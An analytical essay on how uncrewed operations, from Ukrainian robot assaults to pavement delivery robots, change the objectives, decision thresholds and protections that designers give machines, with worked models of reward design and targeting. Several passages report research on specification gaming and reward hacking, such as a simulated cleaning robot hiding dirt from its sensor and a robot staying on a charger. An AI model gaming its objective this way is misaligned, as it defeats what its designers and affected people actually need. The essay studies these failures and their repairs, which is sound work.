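# How removing humans from one's own side changes the objectives designers give machines

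## The question and the terms it needs

An uncrewed operation is one in which nobody on the operator's own side is physically at risk, whether or not a person steers the machines from a distance. Armies run such operations, as do warehouse companies and firms that send empty driverless cars across town. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described a military example, an attack by Ukraine's Third Army Corps on Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, with 28 armed ground robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relayed the claims in English. Axe (2026) put the unusual feature, the absence of soldiers, in the headline *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

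An infantry assault needs many instructions to keep the attackers from killing each other. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Fire Support Planning II*, a handout for new officers, describes the American versions. Where two friendly units converge, their common commander draws a line across which neither may fire without coordinating with the other. A commander can also restrict particular munitions, such as scatterable mines, where friendly troops are or soon will be. An observer who plans a barrage within 600 metres of the defenders' own line starts it farther out and moves it closer in 100-metre steps. The handout also covers no-fire areas, which normally protect civilians.

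Ukrainian planners have their own procedures, but any army that sends 28 machines and no infantry can leave most of the friendly-troop measures blank, though it may still want to stop the robots from destroying one another. Any civilians in the area are still there. The question is what designers and planners do with the rest of their instructions. They might stop drawing fine distinctions, because their own soldiers are no longer there to make them urgent, or they might draw finer ones, because waiting to look no longer puts those soldiers at risk.

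### How designers tell a machine what to do

Suppose a company builds a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along pavements, and trains it by scoring its trips and adjusting its software towards higher scores. The score is the robot's objective function: the quantity designers build a machine to maximise or minimise. If the company rewards only speed, the score is

R = −T

where T is the length of the trip in seconds. A robot that has learned from this score will clip ankles whenever slowing down would cost time. The designers therefore add a penalty for collisions, C:

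R = −T − 30·C

The penalty is part of the objective, and the 30 makes one collision count as much as thirty extra seconds. A shortcut that saves forty seconds but causes one extra collision therefore still raises the score by ten.

A constraint, by contrast, rules out options before any scoring begins. "Never exceed walking pace within two metres of a person" excludes every action that would break the rule, however much time it would save. For some interests, including third-party protection, *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends filtering the possible actions through the constraints, then choosing among those that remain. The paper also notes that real constraints are often probabilistic, so somebody has to decide what chance of violation is acceptable.

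The robot cannot observe "collisions" directly, so it needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a method for finding proxies and illustrates it with driving. The driver in the example wants to save time and money, avoid collisions and spare the passenger discomfort. The proxies for these aims are trip duration, trip cost, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a passenger satisfaction score. The passenger is the only person on that list. Peak acceleration mostly measures what happens to people inside the car, which makes it an odd proxy for collisions with people outside. By momentum alone, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian loses about 5 per cent of its speed, while a car that hits a wall loses all of it. This is a toy example in a paper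 about method, and Shi and Knox advise using several proxies where a machine could game one. Still, a designer could easily write such a list without noticing that it omits people outside the car.

This kind of gaming is easy to produce. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot that can either remove dirt or hide it from a cheap sensor. When trained only on the sensor's reading, the robot scored close to the maximum but never achieved the cleaning its designers wanted. Penalising the hiding behaviours stopped them and restored much of the real cleaning. Designers still use proxies because they have little choice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that a designer's true preferences are too complex to codify exactly.

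The decision threshold is the minimum probability of being right that a machine or a commander requires before acting. Suppose the parcel robot detects something pale and crumpled on the pavement, and its camera software estimates a 90 per cent chance that the object is an empty bag. The robot drives over it if the threshold is 80 per cent and stops if the threshold is 95 per cent.

The specification is everything the designers write down about how they want the machine to behave. It includes the objective, the constraints, the categories the machine must tell apart (bag, dog, person), the test cases it must pass, and its defaults, such as what it does when mud covers the camera. A machine with a human at the controls also has a specification, but much of it sits outside the software, in orders, rules of engagement and whatever results the operators' superiors reward.

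### Who is there when "nobody" is there

Own-side people are those whose safety the designer or operator already has a stake in, such as soldiers, staff and passengers. Adversaries are the people the operator is trying to defeat. The parcel company has none except thieves. Third parties, or strangers, are people the machine can affect who belong to neither group, such as a pedestrian on the pavement or a villager who stayed in a front-line district.

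Reports of operations with "no humans" run together three conditions that differ in who is still exposed.

Sometimes "uncrewed operation" means only that nobody is aboard the vehicle. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters dispatch of September 2026, describes ground drones that carry rations and ammunition to besieged cities and bring injured troops out. Ukraine's defence ministry had counted more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions for the year by June. Friendly soldiers wait at the destination, and the drone may carry a wounded soldier back. The planner therefore has people on their own side to protect throughout the run, so it is not an uncrewed operation in the sense defined above.

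At other times no friendly troops are in the area. Examples include the Lyman assault and an operation by the Lava Regiment, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* reports, citing the unit's press service, that no combatants were on the battlefield and that dozens of planners, scouts, operators and mechanics supported the machines. Adversaries were certainly present. Third parties may be present in any operation like this, and a planner can learn nothing about them from the absence of friendly troops.

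The remaining condition is that nobody is present, as in a simulated room or a warehouse aisle fenced off to everyone but robots. A crude objective hurts no one there as long as people stay out. Most of the confusion in this subject comes from applying that reasoning to a tree line or a street that is called "empty" because none of our own people are there, even though other people may be.

### Four ways for an objective to be cruder

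There are at least four things one could measure to test whether designers' objectives become cruder. The American military's rules and spending provide examples of most of them.

The threshold for acting can fall. The US Department of Defense sets no fixed standard of proof for deciding that a person is a lawful target. Its Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, requires a good-faith judgement that is reasonable in the circumstances. Those circumstances include the risk to civilians from a mistake and "risks to friendly forces", so the required certainty may lawfully vary with the danger to one's own troops. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, examines the passage in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

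Designers can also have a machine distinguish fewer categories. Soldiers use the term discrimination for separating legitimate targets from everyone and everything else, which involves more than telling soldiers from civilians. Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. Somebody watching through the robot's camera had to distinguish enemies who had given up from those still fighting. A fair count of categories should leave out "friend", since planners lose nothing by dropping it when no friends are present, and include only the kinds of people they still distinguish among those who remain.

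Less money and time can go into checking. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, a team of ten shrank to one person. Central Command's commander said in May 2026 that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation, after 13,629 munitions had been used. The Intercept attributes all this to the department's leadership and budgets; none of it followed from a switch to robots. So a drop in checking after an army adopts uncrewed systems would not by itself show that the systems caused it. Headcount is also an imperfect proxy for checking. In an army exercise, an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed for a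 civilian assessment by 97 per cent, which could mean better checking with fewer people or just faster paperwork.

Finally, designers can have a machine act by default, rather than hold back, when it is in doubt. The default in the American manual has changed. From its first publication in 2015, the manual rejected any legal duty to presume that a person is a civilian, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recount in the same Lieber Institute series. Since 2023 it has required commanders to start from that presumption.

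These measures need not move together. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Defense shifted its default towards restraint and announced a new section in the manual on precautions for verifying targets. Two years later it dismissed most of the staff who specialised in protecting civilians, which reduced its capacity to follow the more cautious rule. The default and the threshold can also differ in how cautious they are. Corn points out that the value of a presumption depends on how much information is needed to rebut it. A commander who must presume civilian status, but may set the presumption aside on weak evidence, has a cautious default and a low threshold. Similarly, the parcel company might fit a better camera that distinguishes twelve kinds of obstacle, then lower the threshold for driving on because its engineers trust the camera. Whether pedestrians end up safer depends on the resulting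 error rate, which cannot be determined from either change alone.

### Two neighbouring questions

Whether a human controls a machine is separate from whether humans are at risk beside it. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has picked. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows that even this distinction is loose. The Altius, an uncrewed drone made by the American company Anduril, can fly a whole attack by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision. Russia's V2U, also uncrewed, can reportedly find and strike targets with no operator involved. The Lyman robots were under remote control,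 according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title describes the attack as the first in history to use only robots. Conversely, a warship with hundreds of sailors aboard may carry a gun that fires at incoming missiles automatically.

People also ask whether uncrewed forces make war easier to start, because leaders who risk no soldiers have less to explain at home. That question concerns the number of operations, whereas the design of objectives affects the average harm each one does. Total harm is the product of the two, so an army could become more careful in each attack and still hurt more people by attacking more often.

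In Ukraine it is hard to separate cases where robots replace infantry from cases where they make possible an assault that would not otherwise happen. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and sectors where at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. For a commander in that position, the alternative to a robot assault may be no assault. Isolating the effect on objectives still requires comparing the same task, near the same strangers, with and without own-side people.

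### Shield or competitor

Two hypotheses predict opposite results from that comparison.

The precautions designers take to protect their own people also protect anyone else nearby. Once their own people are gone, designers drop those precautions and give their machines cruder objectives.

Protecting one's own people conflicts with protecting strangers, because waiting, checking and holding back put one's own people in danger. Once those people are no longer present, designers can give machines more careful objectives.

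The Marine Corps rules on munitions fit the shield hypothesis. A commander who keeps scatterable mines out of an area because friendly troops will pass through it also spares any farmer who lives there. This is incidental protection, meaning safety that third parties gain from a measure someone adopted to protect their own side. The Law of War Manual supports the opposite view. If "risks to friendly forces" can justify firing on less information, a commander has less excuse for haste when no friendly forces are at risk.

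Both mechanisms can operate in one attack, on different parts of the specification. Planners of a robot assault might lift the restriction on mines and also let the operators watch a doorway for ten minutes before they shoot. Some protections may not change. A no-fire area that a host government has drawn around a town does not depend on where the attacker's soldiers are, so it can remain in force when robots replace them.

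## Why people are left out of an objective and what optimisation then does to them

Suppose the parcel company's robots recognise people only when they are upright, so the software treats somebody who has fallen on the pavement as luggage. To add the category "person lying down", the company must collect and label images of people on the ground, perhaps fit a second camera, and run new tests. Trips will also be slower, because the robots will mistake some heaps of clothes for people and stop. These expenses and delays are the specification cost of the distinction.

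Say this cost, c, is £200,000 a year, and the new category would prevent injuries worth £500,000 a year to the people who would otherwise suffer them. If the company bears all of that harm, through damages, fines or lost business, it saves money by adding the category. If it bears a tenth, it would be spending £200,000 to save £50,000. A company that looks only at its accounts adds the distinction when

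bH > c

where H is the harm prevented and b is the share of it that the company bears. Everybody taken together gains whenever H exceeds c, but with these figures the company has to bear more than 40 per cent of the harm before it will act.

Now suppose staff walk beside the robots and sometimes fall in front of them. The company bears nearly all the cost of hurting its own staff, and the same camera and software would protect them too. The condition becomes

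H_own + bH > c

where H_own is the harm to staff that the category would prevent. If that is £180,000 a year and b is still a tenth, the company compares £230,000 with £200,000 and buys the camera. Pedestrians get £500,000 worth of protection that the company would never have bought for them alone. Once the robots go out unaccompanied, only the £50,000 is left, and the camera goes.

This is the shield hypothesis in its simplest form, and it holds only under certain conditions. The same measure must protect both pedestrians and staff. If the robots had recognised staff by radio badges, pedestrians would have gained nothing from the system and lost nothing when the company removed it. The company must also bear too little of the pedestrians' harm for protecting them alone to justify the cost. If b were a half, the company would keep the camera even with no staff present.

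Not every omission comes from a calculation like this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares a machine's objective with a contract. Contracts leave things out because somebody made a mistake, a term would be hard to enforce, or thinking it through and drafting it costs too much. Objectives have similar gaps, and many engineers have little practice at filling them. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) calls specifying the reward one of the hardest parts of applying reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewards) to real problems. Most researchers in the field report results on standard benchmarks whose reward functions somebody else has already written.

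### Customers, staff and strangers

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain why market forces push firms to protect their customers but not strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if it gives its customers food poisoning, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. They add that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in 1989, to $23.6 billion in the next. This is weak evidence, since revenue also depends on other things such as the oil price, but it does show that sales didn't collapse.

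The same is true of employees. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, points out that workers who know a job is dangerous will take it only if the wage makes up for the danger, so the employer pays for the risk in advance. Under this theory, the people a firm would protect without legal pressure are therefore largely those on its own side. When an operation puts no passengers or staff at risk, the firm no longer pays for danger through lower sales or higher wages.

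The market protects customers only if they can tell which sellers are dangerous. In one of Shavell's cases, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot judge any particular restaurant. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene then cannot charge more for its meals, and standards stay low everywhere. Passengers who cannot tell a careful driverless-car company from a careless one are in the same position, so a company's objective may leave out their safety even though they are its customers.

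For strangers, the pressure has to come mainly from the law, and its effect depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, injurers pay only if they failed to take due care. Taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing to the pedestrians they still hit, so fares don't cover the cost of those accidents and passengers take more rides than they would if fares did. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so fares rise and people take fewer rides. A negligence rule can therefore produce a careful specification and still allow too many trips. Shavell also assumes, for simplicity, that courts can easily tell whether somebody took due care. If no court has considered whether a pavement robot should recognise people lying down, the company may pay nothing for leaving them out.

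The maker of a machine is often not its user. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask who should pay when a buyer's use of a product hurts somebody else. If buyers can afford the damages, the law can hold them alone liable, because they will demand safe products and competing manufacturers will supply them. If buyers cannot pay, manufacturers build for the buyers' preferences alone and spend too little on safety.

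Suppose a shopkeeper with £20,000 to lose is choosing a delivery robot. An accident would do £100,000 of damage to strangers, and a £300 sensor would cut the chance of one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent over the robot's life. The sensor would save strangers £1,000 on average but the shopkeeper only £200, because the shopkeeper cannot pay more than £20,000, so the shopkeeper turns it down. When buyers are alike, Hay and Spier's remedy is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the buyer cannot. The manufacturer is then liable for the remaining £80,000, and fitting the sensor saves it £800 on average. After paying £300 for the sensor, it can sell the safer robot for £500 less than the one without it.

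Holding manufacturers liable can backfire when buyers differ. If the careful buyers are also the most sensitive to price, they leave the market first when manufacturers raise prices to cover their liability, and the careless ones stay. Hay and Spier show that in some such cases it would be better not to hold the manufacturer liable at all. Taxes or compulsory insurance can correct how many machines people buy, but will not by themselves lead manufacturers to fit safer sensors.

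An army fits this theory less well, because it has no customers. Volunteers can hold out for better pay or equipment, as employees do, but conscripts cannot. An army bears part of the harm of a villager's death through courts, politics, the press and its officers' consciences, and experiments on delegation suggest that conscience may weigh less on people who act through a machine. For an army as for a firm, withdrawing its own people removes H_own from the sum. It does not directly change b, the share of strangers' harm that the operator bears, but it could do so indirectly, for example if soldiers on the ground used to report what happened to villagers and nobody does now.

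### What an optimiser does with a missing interest

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a machine will make people left out of its objective as badly off as it can, even though its designer might expect it to be neutral towards them.

One model represents the world as a list of L attributes, such as speed of delivery or safety on the pavement. A human cares about all of them and prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising one attribute uses up some of what is available for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy until it can increase it no further.

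Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so its state would not be final.

The parcel robots make a small example. Let A be delivery speed and B the ease and safety of pedestrians, each in points, and let the total that matters be A + B. The faster the robots go, the more often people have to step aside, and each extra point of speed costs pedestrians more than the last:

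B can be at most 10 − A²/10

The robots start in the depot, with A at 0 and B at 10. The company tells them to maximise A.

| Delivery speed, A | Pedestrians, B | Total, A + B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

At first the incomplete objective works well. Going faster does pedestrians little harm, and the total rises to 12.5. After that, the harm to pedestrians from each gain in speed outweighs the benefit, but the robots' score keeps rising, so they speed up until B reaches its floor. If the company had told them to maximise A + B, they would have stopped at a speed of 5.

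Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put revenue and quality into the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The eventual result is a loss whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

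The second theorem gives the condition under which things can get arbitrarily bad. For any level of total value, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will end below that level, provided at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. This holds if and only if, for every level, the set of possible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The table has this property because, beyond some point, more speed is never worth what must be given up for it.

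The conditions also show where the result fails, and the example can be changed to illustrate each case.

- **Nothing is shared.** If the robots had their own tunnel, speed would cost pedestrians nothing and the missing term would do no harm. A properly fenced warehouse aisle is like this.
- **The floor is high.** Suppose railings and speed limits keep B from falling below 7.5. The robots then stop at a speed of 5, the best possible point, without any mention of pedestrians in their objective. With a floor of 0 they finish with a total of 10, no worse than at the start.
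- **The optimiser is weak.** Robots that never manage a speed above 4 produce a total of 12.4.
- **The robot leaves missing attributes alone.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can hold everything unmentioned constant, a gain in a suitably written proxy is a real gain. But holding B at 10 would keep the parcel robots in the depot, because any speed at all costs pedestrians something.
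- **Somebody keeps revising the objective.** The human can put in whichever attributes currently bring the most value for the resources they use, watch, and change the list as that changes. In the table, speed brings more than pedestrians' ease up to 5, where the company should stop or rewrite the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the human's reactions. Against a robot that may waste resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

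That last remedy depends on what the person watching cares about. In the paper, the human cares about every attribute but failed to write some of them down, so they step in when they see the total falling. A company that bears a tenth of the harm to pedestrians would track A + B/10, which keeps rising until the speed reaches 50, where B is −240. It would see no reason to intervene until long after the pedestrians would have wanted it to.

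NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and its meta-review was positive overall but recorded concerns about how the results apply to current real-world settings and about conditions that were hard to follow. The concern about application seems right for a single parcel robot, which has bumpers, a top speed and limited intelligence. The paper's theorem matters more as designers use stronger optimisers and remove the limits that used to constrain them.

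A small error in the weights can ruin an objective even after the missing people are added to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that reward a useful step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. It proves that when the real goal brings large but rare rewards, even a small reward for the step can make the best-scoring behaviour useless. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, but each delivery then requires another hundred minutes of driving back and reloading, so the robot averages about one point a minute. The designer also gives it 5 points for each minute spent charging, because it needs a charged battery. A robot that maximises its average score will stay on the charger. Similarly, if a company awarded points each time its robots stopped for a pedestrian, the robots could start looking for pedestrians to stop for.

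### Repairs and what designers must know to use them

Some researchers have tried to build machines that cope with an incomplete objective. Their methods differ in how much the designers have to know about the people the objective leaves out.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, given where the designer expected to use it. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths while avoiding grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. A robot that follows her objective literally will drive through lava if that route is shorter.

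The alternative starts from an assumption about designers: they tend to write objectives that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols, the probability that a designer who truly wants w* writes down the proxy w is proportional to

exp(β × the true value, under w*, of what a robot following w does in training)

β measures how good the designer is at this. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the proxy which objectives the designer might have. The training maps contained no lava, so an objective that penalises lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The proxy therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and it keeps both possibilities open. If it plans for the worst case, it goes around the lava.

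Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps with 5 per cent lava. Robots using their method entered lava less often than robots that optimised the proxy as written. The method also helped when the robots had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. It helped less when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the robot could then misclassify lava as one of these familiar categories before the method could account for any uncertainty. The same problem arises when software labels a person on the pavement as luggage.

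Designers can use the method without knowing what the missing party wants, or even that it exists. But they need an accurate record of the training environment and a range of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one. The robot's sensors must also register the newcomer as unfamiliar. A robot that avoids everything new would also miss opportunities, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

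The method can correct an objective that leaves people out because its designers forgot them, but not one that leaves them out because its designers did not care. If a company trained its robots only in an empty yard, the robots would treat the first pedestrian they met as something the company might care about. If it trained them on busy pavements, watched them push past people and left the objective unchanged, they would correctly infer that the company did not mind. The method therefore recovers more easily from training in which nobody was present.

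*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) takes another approach, called attainable utility preservation. The robot receives its normal reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Spilling paint would make many possible tasks harder for a factory robot, so the penalty discourages spills even though the objective doesn't mention paint. Turner generated the other goals at random, so they carried no information about what the designer wanted, but the robots still behaved cautiously in small simulated worlds. The method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die.

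Designers using this penalty need to know almost nothing about the missing people, but it covers only the robot's own abilities. A parcel robot that waits on a wheelchair ramp can still do everything it could do before, even though it blocks a person in a wheelchair. Turner hopes more broadly that a robot that keeps many options open will still be able to serve the correct objective once somebody supplies it. That helps people left out by mistake, as long as whoever corrects the objective has them in mind.

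The ramp is the kind of case that Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, set out to cover. They add other agents' expected welfare to the robot's reward. In the basic version, the robot's reward at the end of its task is

α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × (the average value of the final state to others)

where γ discounts the future. The average runs over a set of guesses about what others value, each weighted by its probability. The two α terms are "caring coefficients". With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 0, the robot ignores everybody else.

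Suppose a parcel robot can finish in a doorway, where it gains 10 points and the residents lose 8, or at the kerb, where it gains 7 and they lose nothing. We ignore discounting and set α₁, the weight on the robot's own points, to 1. If α₂, the weight on the residents' points, is 0.2, the robot chooses the doorway, which scores 8.4 to the kerb's 7. If α₂ is above 0.375, it chooses the kerb.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer several variations. The robot can plan for the worst of its guesses instead of their average, or lose points for making others worse off without gaining any for making them better off. It can also give each agent its own weight, or consider only whoever would end up worst off. They illustrate the approach in a simulated workshop where agents share tools and a single factory key, and where a self-centred agent might carry a tool all shift after it has finished using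 it.

This method demands the most knowledge. Designers must supply a plausible set of things that others might value, though they do not have to name those others or say how many there are. Somebody also has to choose the coefficients. An army could set the coefficient for its own soldiers at 1 and for villagers at 0.1. If it then replaced the soldiers with robots, the soldiers' term would disappear from the formula, and the villagers' coefficient would stay at 0.1 until somebody changed it.

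The more recent *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* recommends protecting third parties with constraints, which need no such coefficient, but designers still have to think of the third party before they can write a constraint.

### Absent, or without a say

This account assumes that people are left out of an objective because of the circumstances of the operation: who is there, how hard it is to recognise them, and who bears the consequences if they get hurt. A rival explanation is that designers leave out people who have no say in the design, wherever those people are.

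The parcel robot supports this view. Its customer is never on the pavement, yet the first version of the objective consisted entirely of the customer's wish for speed. The pedestrian, who is right in front of the robot, was added later as a penalty. Shi and Knox's driving example similarly listed the passenger but no pedestrians. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real case in Los Gatos, California, where navigation software sent drivers along suburban short cuts that could not take the traffic, and the roads clogged. The residents were present throughout but were not the people asking for directions.

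In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum says that designers who want a machine to reflect society's views must settle three things: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The issue here is standing, a term that can be extended to whose interests count. Baum argues that designers cannot avoid these choices by deferring to society, because they must first decide who belongs to it. The repair methods deal mostly with measurement and aggregation. *Be Considerate*, for example, has a formula for combining welfare, but it covers only the people someone has chosen to include.

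Gilbert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report, which would at least make such choices visible. It records what a system optimises, which alternatives the designers considered, what they expect to happen and what evidence would change their minds. The designers update it after release, as the system and its effects change, and other people can read it and object. The proposal explicitly covers harm to third parties as well as to those immediately affected. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. A report gives outsiders information but no power to change anything, so it helps most where somebody is already willing to listen to their objections.

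Hedgehogs are an extreme case of those who live where a machine operates but have no say in its design. They live in gardens, come out at night, and often stay still or roll up when threatened, which gives them little protection from a robotic lawnmower. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had already died of other causes. Every machine had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing under 200 grams. Some models did severe damage while others consistently did none, so a safer design was possible at prices people were already paying.

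The European safety standard for robotic mowers covered danger to people and included tests with artificial feet, but it had no test for hedgehogs. A manufacturer could meet every requirement and still sell a mower that cut hedgehogs open.

After the research drew wide publicity, Rasmussen's team worked with manufacturers and, in a second study published in 2024, tested 19 models and designed a standard hedgehog safety test. The first study had found that pivoting blades, protective plates and front-wheel drive made mowers safer, but the second found no clear effect of the technical features it examined. Also in 2024, Cologne banned robotic mowers from running at night. This rule is very easy to specify because it requires only a clock, not a way to recognise hedgehogs.

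The hedgehogs had been in the gardens all along, but scientists, journalists and city officials had now begun to speak for them. This favours the explanation based on having a say, though it does not rule out the one based on cost. A small animal lying still in the grass is harder to detect than a foot, and before the publicity manufacturers faced no penalty for hurting a hedgehog. Publicity raises b, the share of the harm that the maker bears, so having a say may work largely through the incentives described above.

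The two explanations differ more clearly about what happens when an army replaces infantry with robots. Villagers nearby have little say in either the infantry's orders or the robots' specification. If their treatment depends on having a say, it should stay about the same after the change. If it worsens, they had probably been sharing protections meant for the soldiers, or the soldiers had been speaking up for them.

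## A model of how own-side lives change the rule for acting

The soldiers' presence can help or harm the villagers when a person or machine has to decide whether to shoot. Suppose an armed robot watching a path at dusk detects a figure, and its software estimates a probability p that the figure is hostile. The robot can shoot or hold fire. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe how any army sets its weapons.

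Let F be the cost of hitting somebody who is not hostile and M the cost of sparing somebody who is. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot shoots, its expected loss is (1 − p)F, because the figure is harmless with probability 1 − p. If it holds fire, its expected loss is pM. Shooting is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If hitting a harmless person is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the probability that the target is an enemy must be above 80 per cent before the robot shoots.

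This threshold is a standard result. Elkan (2001) derives it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any machine that sorts cases into two classes, and points out that the best decision can go against the more probable class. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

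Lawyers have reached much the same inequality. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose that an attack on a doubtful target is lawful when the value of its intended effect times the probability of achieving it exceeds the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it. They offer the formula as an aid to thought and warn commanders against applying it mechanically. Their harm term counts civilians and other protected people but leaves out the attacker's own troops. A commander has other reasons not to shoot his own troops, so F needs one part for protected people and another for those troops.

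### Friends in the line of fire and friends in danger

Count the life of one friendly soldier as 1. Let f be the share of friends among the non-hostile people whom the robot might mistake for enemies, and w the weight its designers give a civilian life compared with a friendly one. Then

F = f + (1 − f)w

Sparing an enemy has two costs as well. One is the target's military value, m, and the other is the danger the target poses to friendly soldiers, r:

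M = m + r

The American manual mentions risks to civilians and to friendly forces, which correspond to w and r. As Schmitt notes for the Lieber Institute, the manual also lists the expected military advantage, which corresponds to m.

When an army withdraws its own people, f and r both become zero. The threshold is then w/(w + m), which may be higher or lower than before.

Suppose that in two places w is 0.2 and m is 0.1, so designers value a civilian's life at a fifth of a friendly soldier's and killing an enemy at a tenth. The first place is a crossroads behind the front, where half the harmless passers-by are friendly soldiers (f = 0.5) and an enemy who slips through has a 5% chance of killing a friendly soldier (r = 0.05). The second is a contested town, where only 5% of harmless people are friendly soldiers (f = 0.05) but an enemy left alone has a 50% chance of killing one (r = 0.5).

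| | F with soldiers | M with soldiers | Threshold with soldiers | Threshold without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Town | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Once the soldiers leave, F is 0.2 and M is 0.1 in both places, so the threshold is 0.67 in both. Civilians at the crossroads are no longer protected by the army's fear of shooting its own men. Civilians in the town had been put at risk to protect the soldiers, since a threshold of 0.29 allows the robot to shoot at figures who are probably harmless. Later sections discuss real cases that resemble each.

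The threshold falls if F/M is larger with the soldiers there than without them:

(f + (1 − f)w)/(m + r) > w/m

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

f(1 − w)/w > r/m

The left side is the extra caution that friends create, which is how common they are times how much more their lives count than civilians' do. The right side is the danger friends face relative to the target's military value. At the crossroads, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.5, so the threshold falls. In the town, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 5, so the threshold rises.

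If every friendly soldier had a transponder that the robot recognised, like the radio badges of the parcel company's staff, f would be zero from the start, and withdrawing the soldiers could only raise the threshold.

Much depends on w. At w = 1 designers value a civilian as highly as a soldier, so the left side is zero and the threshold can never fall. It rises to 0.91 in both places, from 0.87 at the crossroads and about 0.63 in the town. As w approaches zero, the left side grows without limit, and the threshold falls wherever any friends were mixed in with the civilians. With w at 0.01 it drops from 0.77 to 0.09 at the crossroads. In the town it stays at about 0.09, which is hardly reassuring for the people who live there. The direction changes at

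w = f/(f + r/m)

which is 0.5 at the crossroads and about 0.01 in the town. Experiments that measure how people weigh strangers against their own side therefore bear directly on the question.

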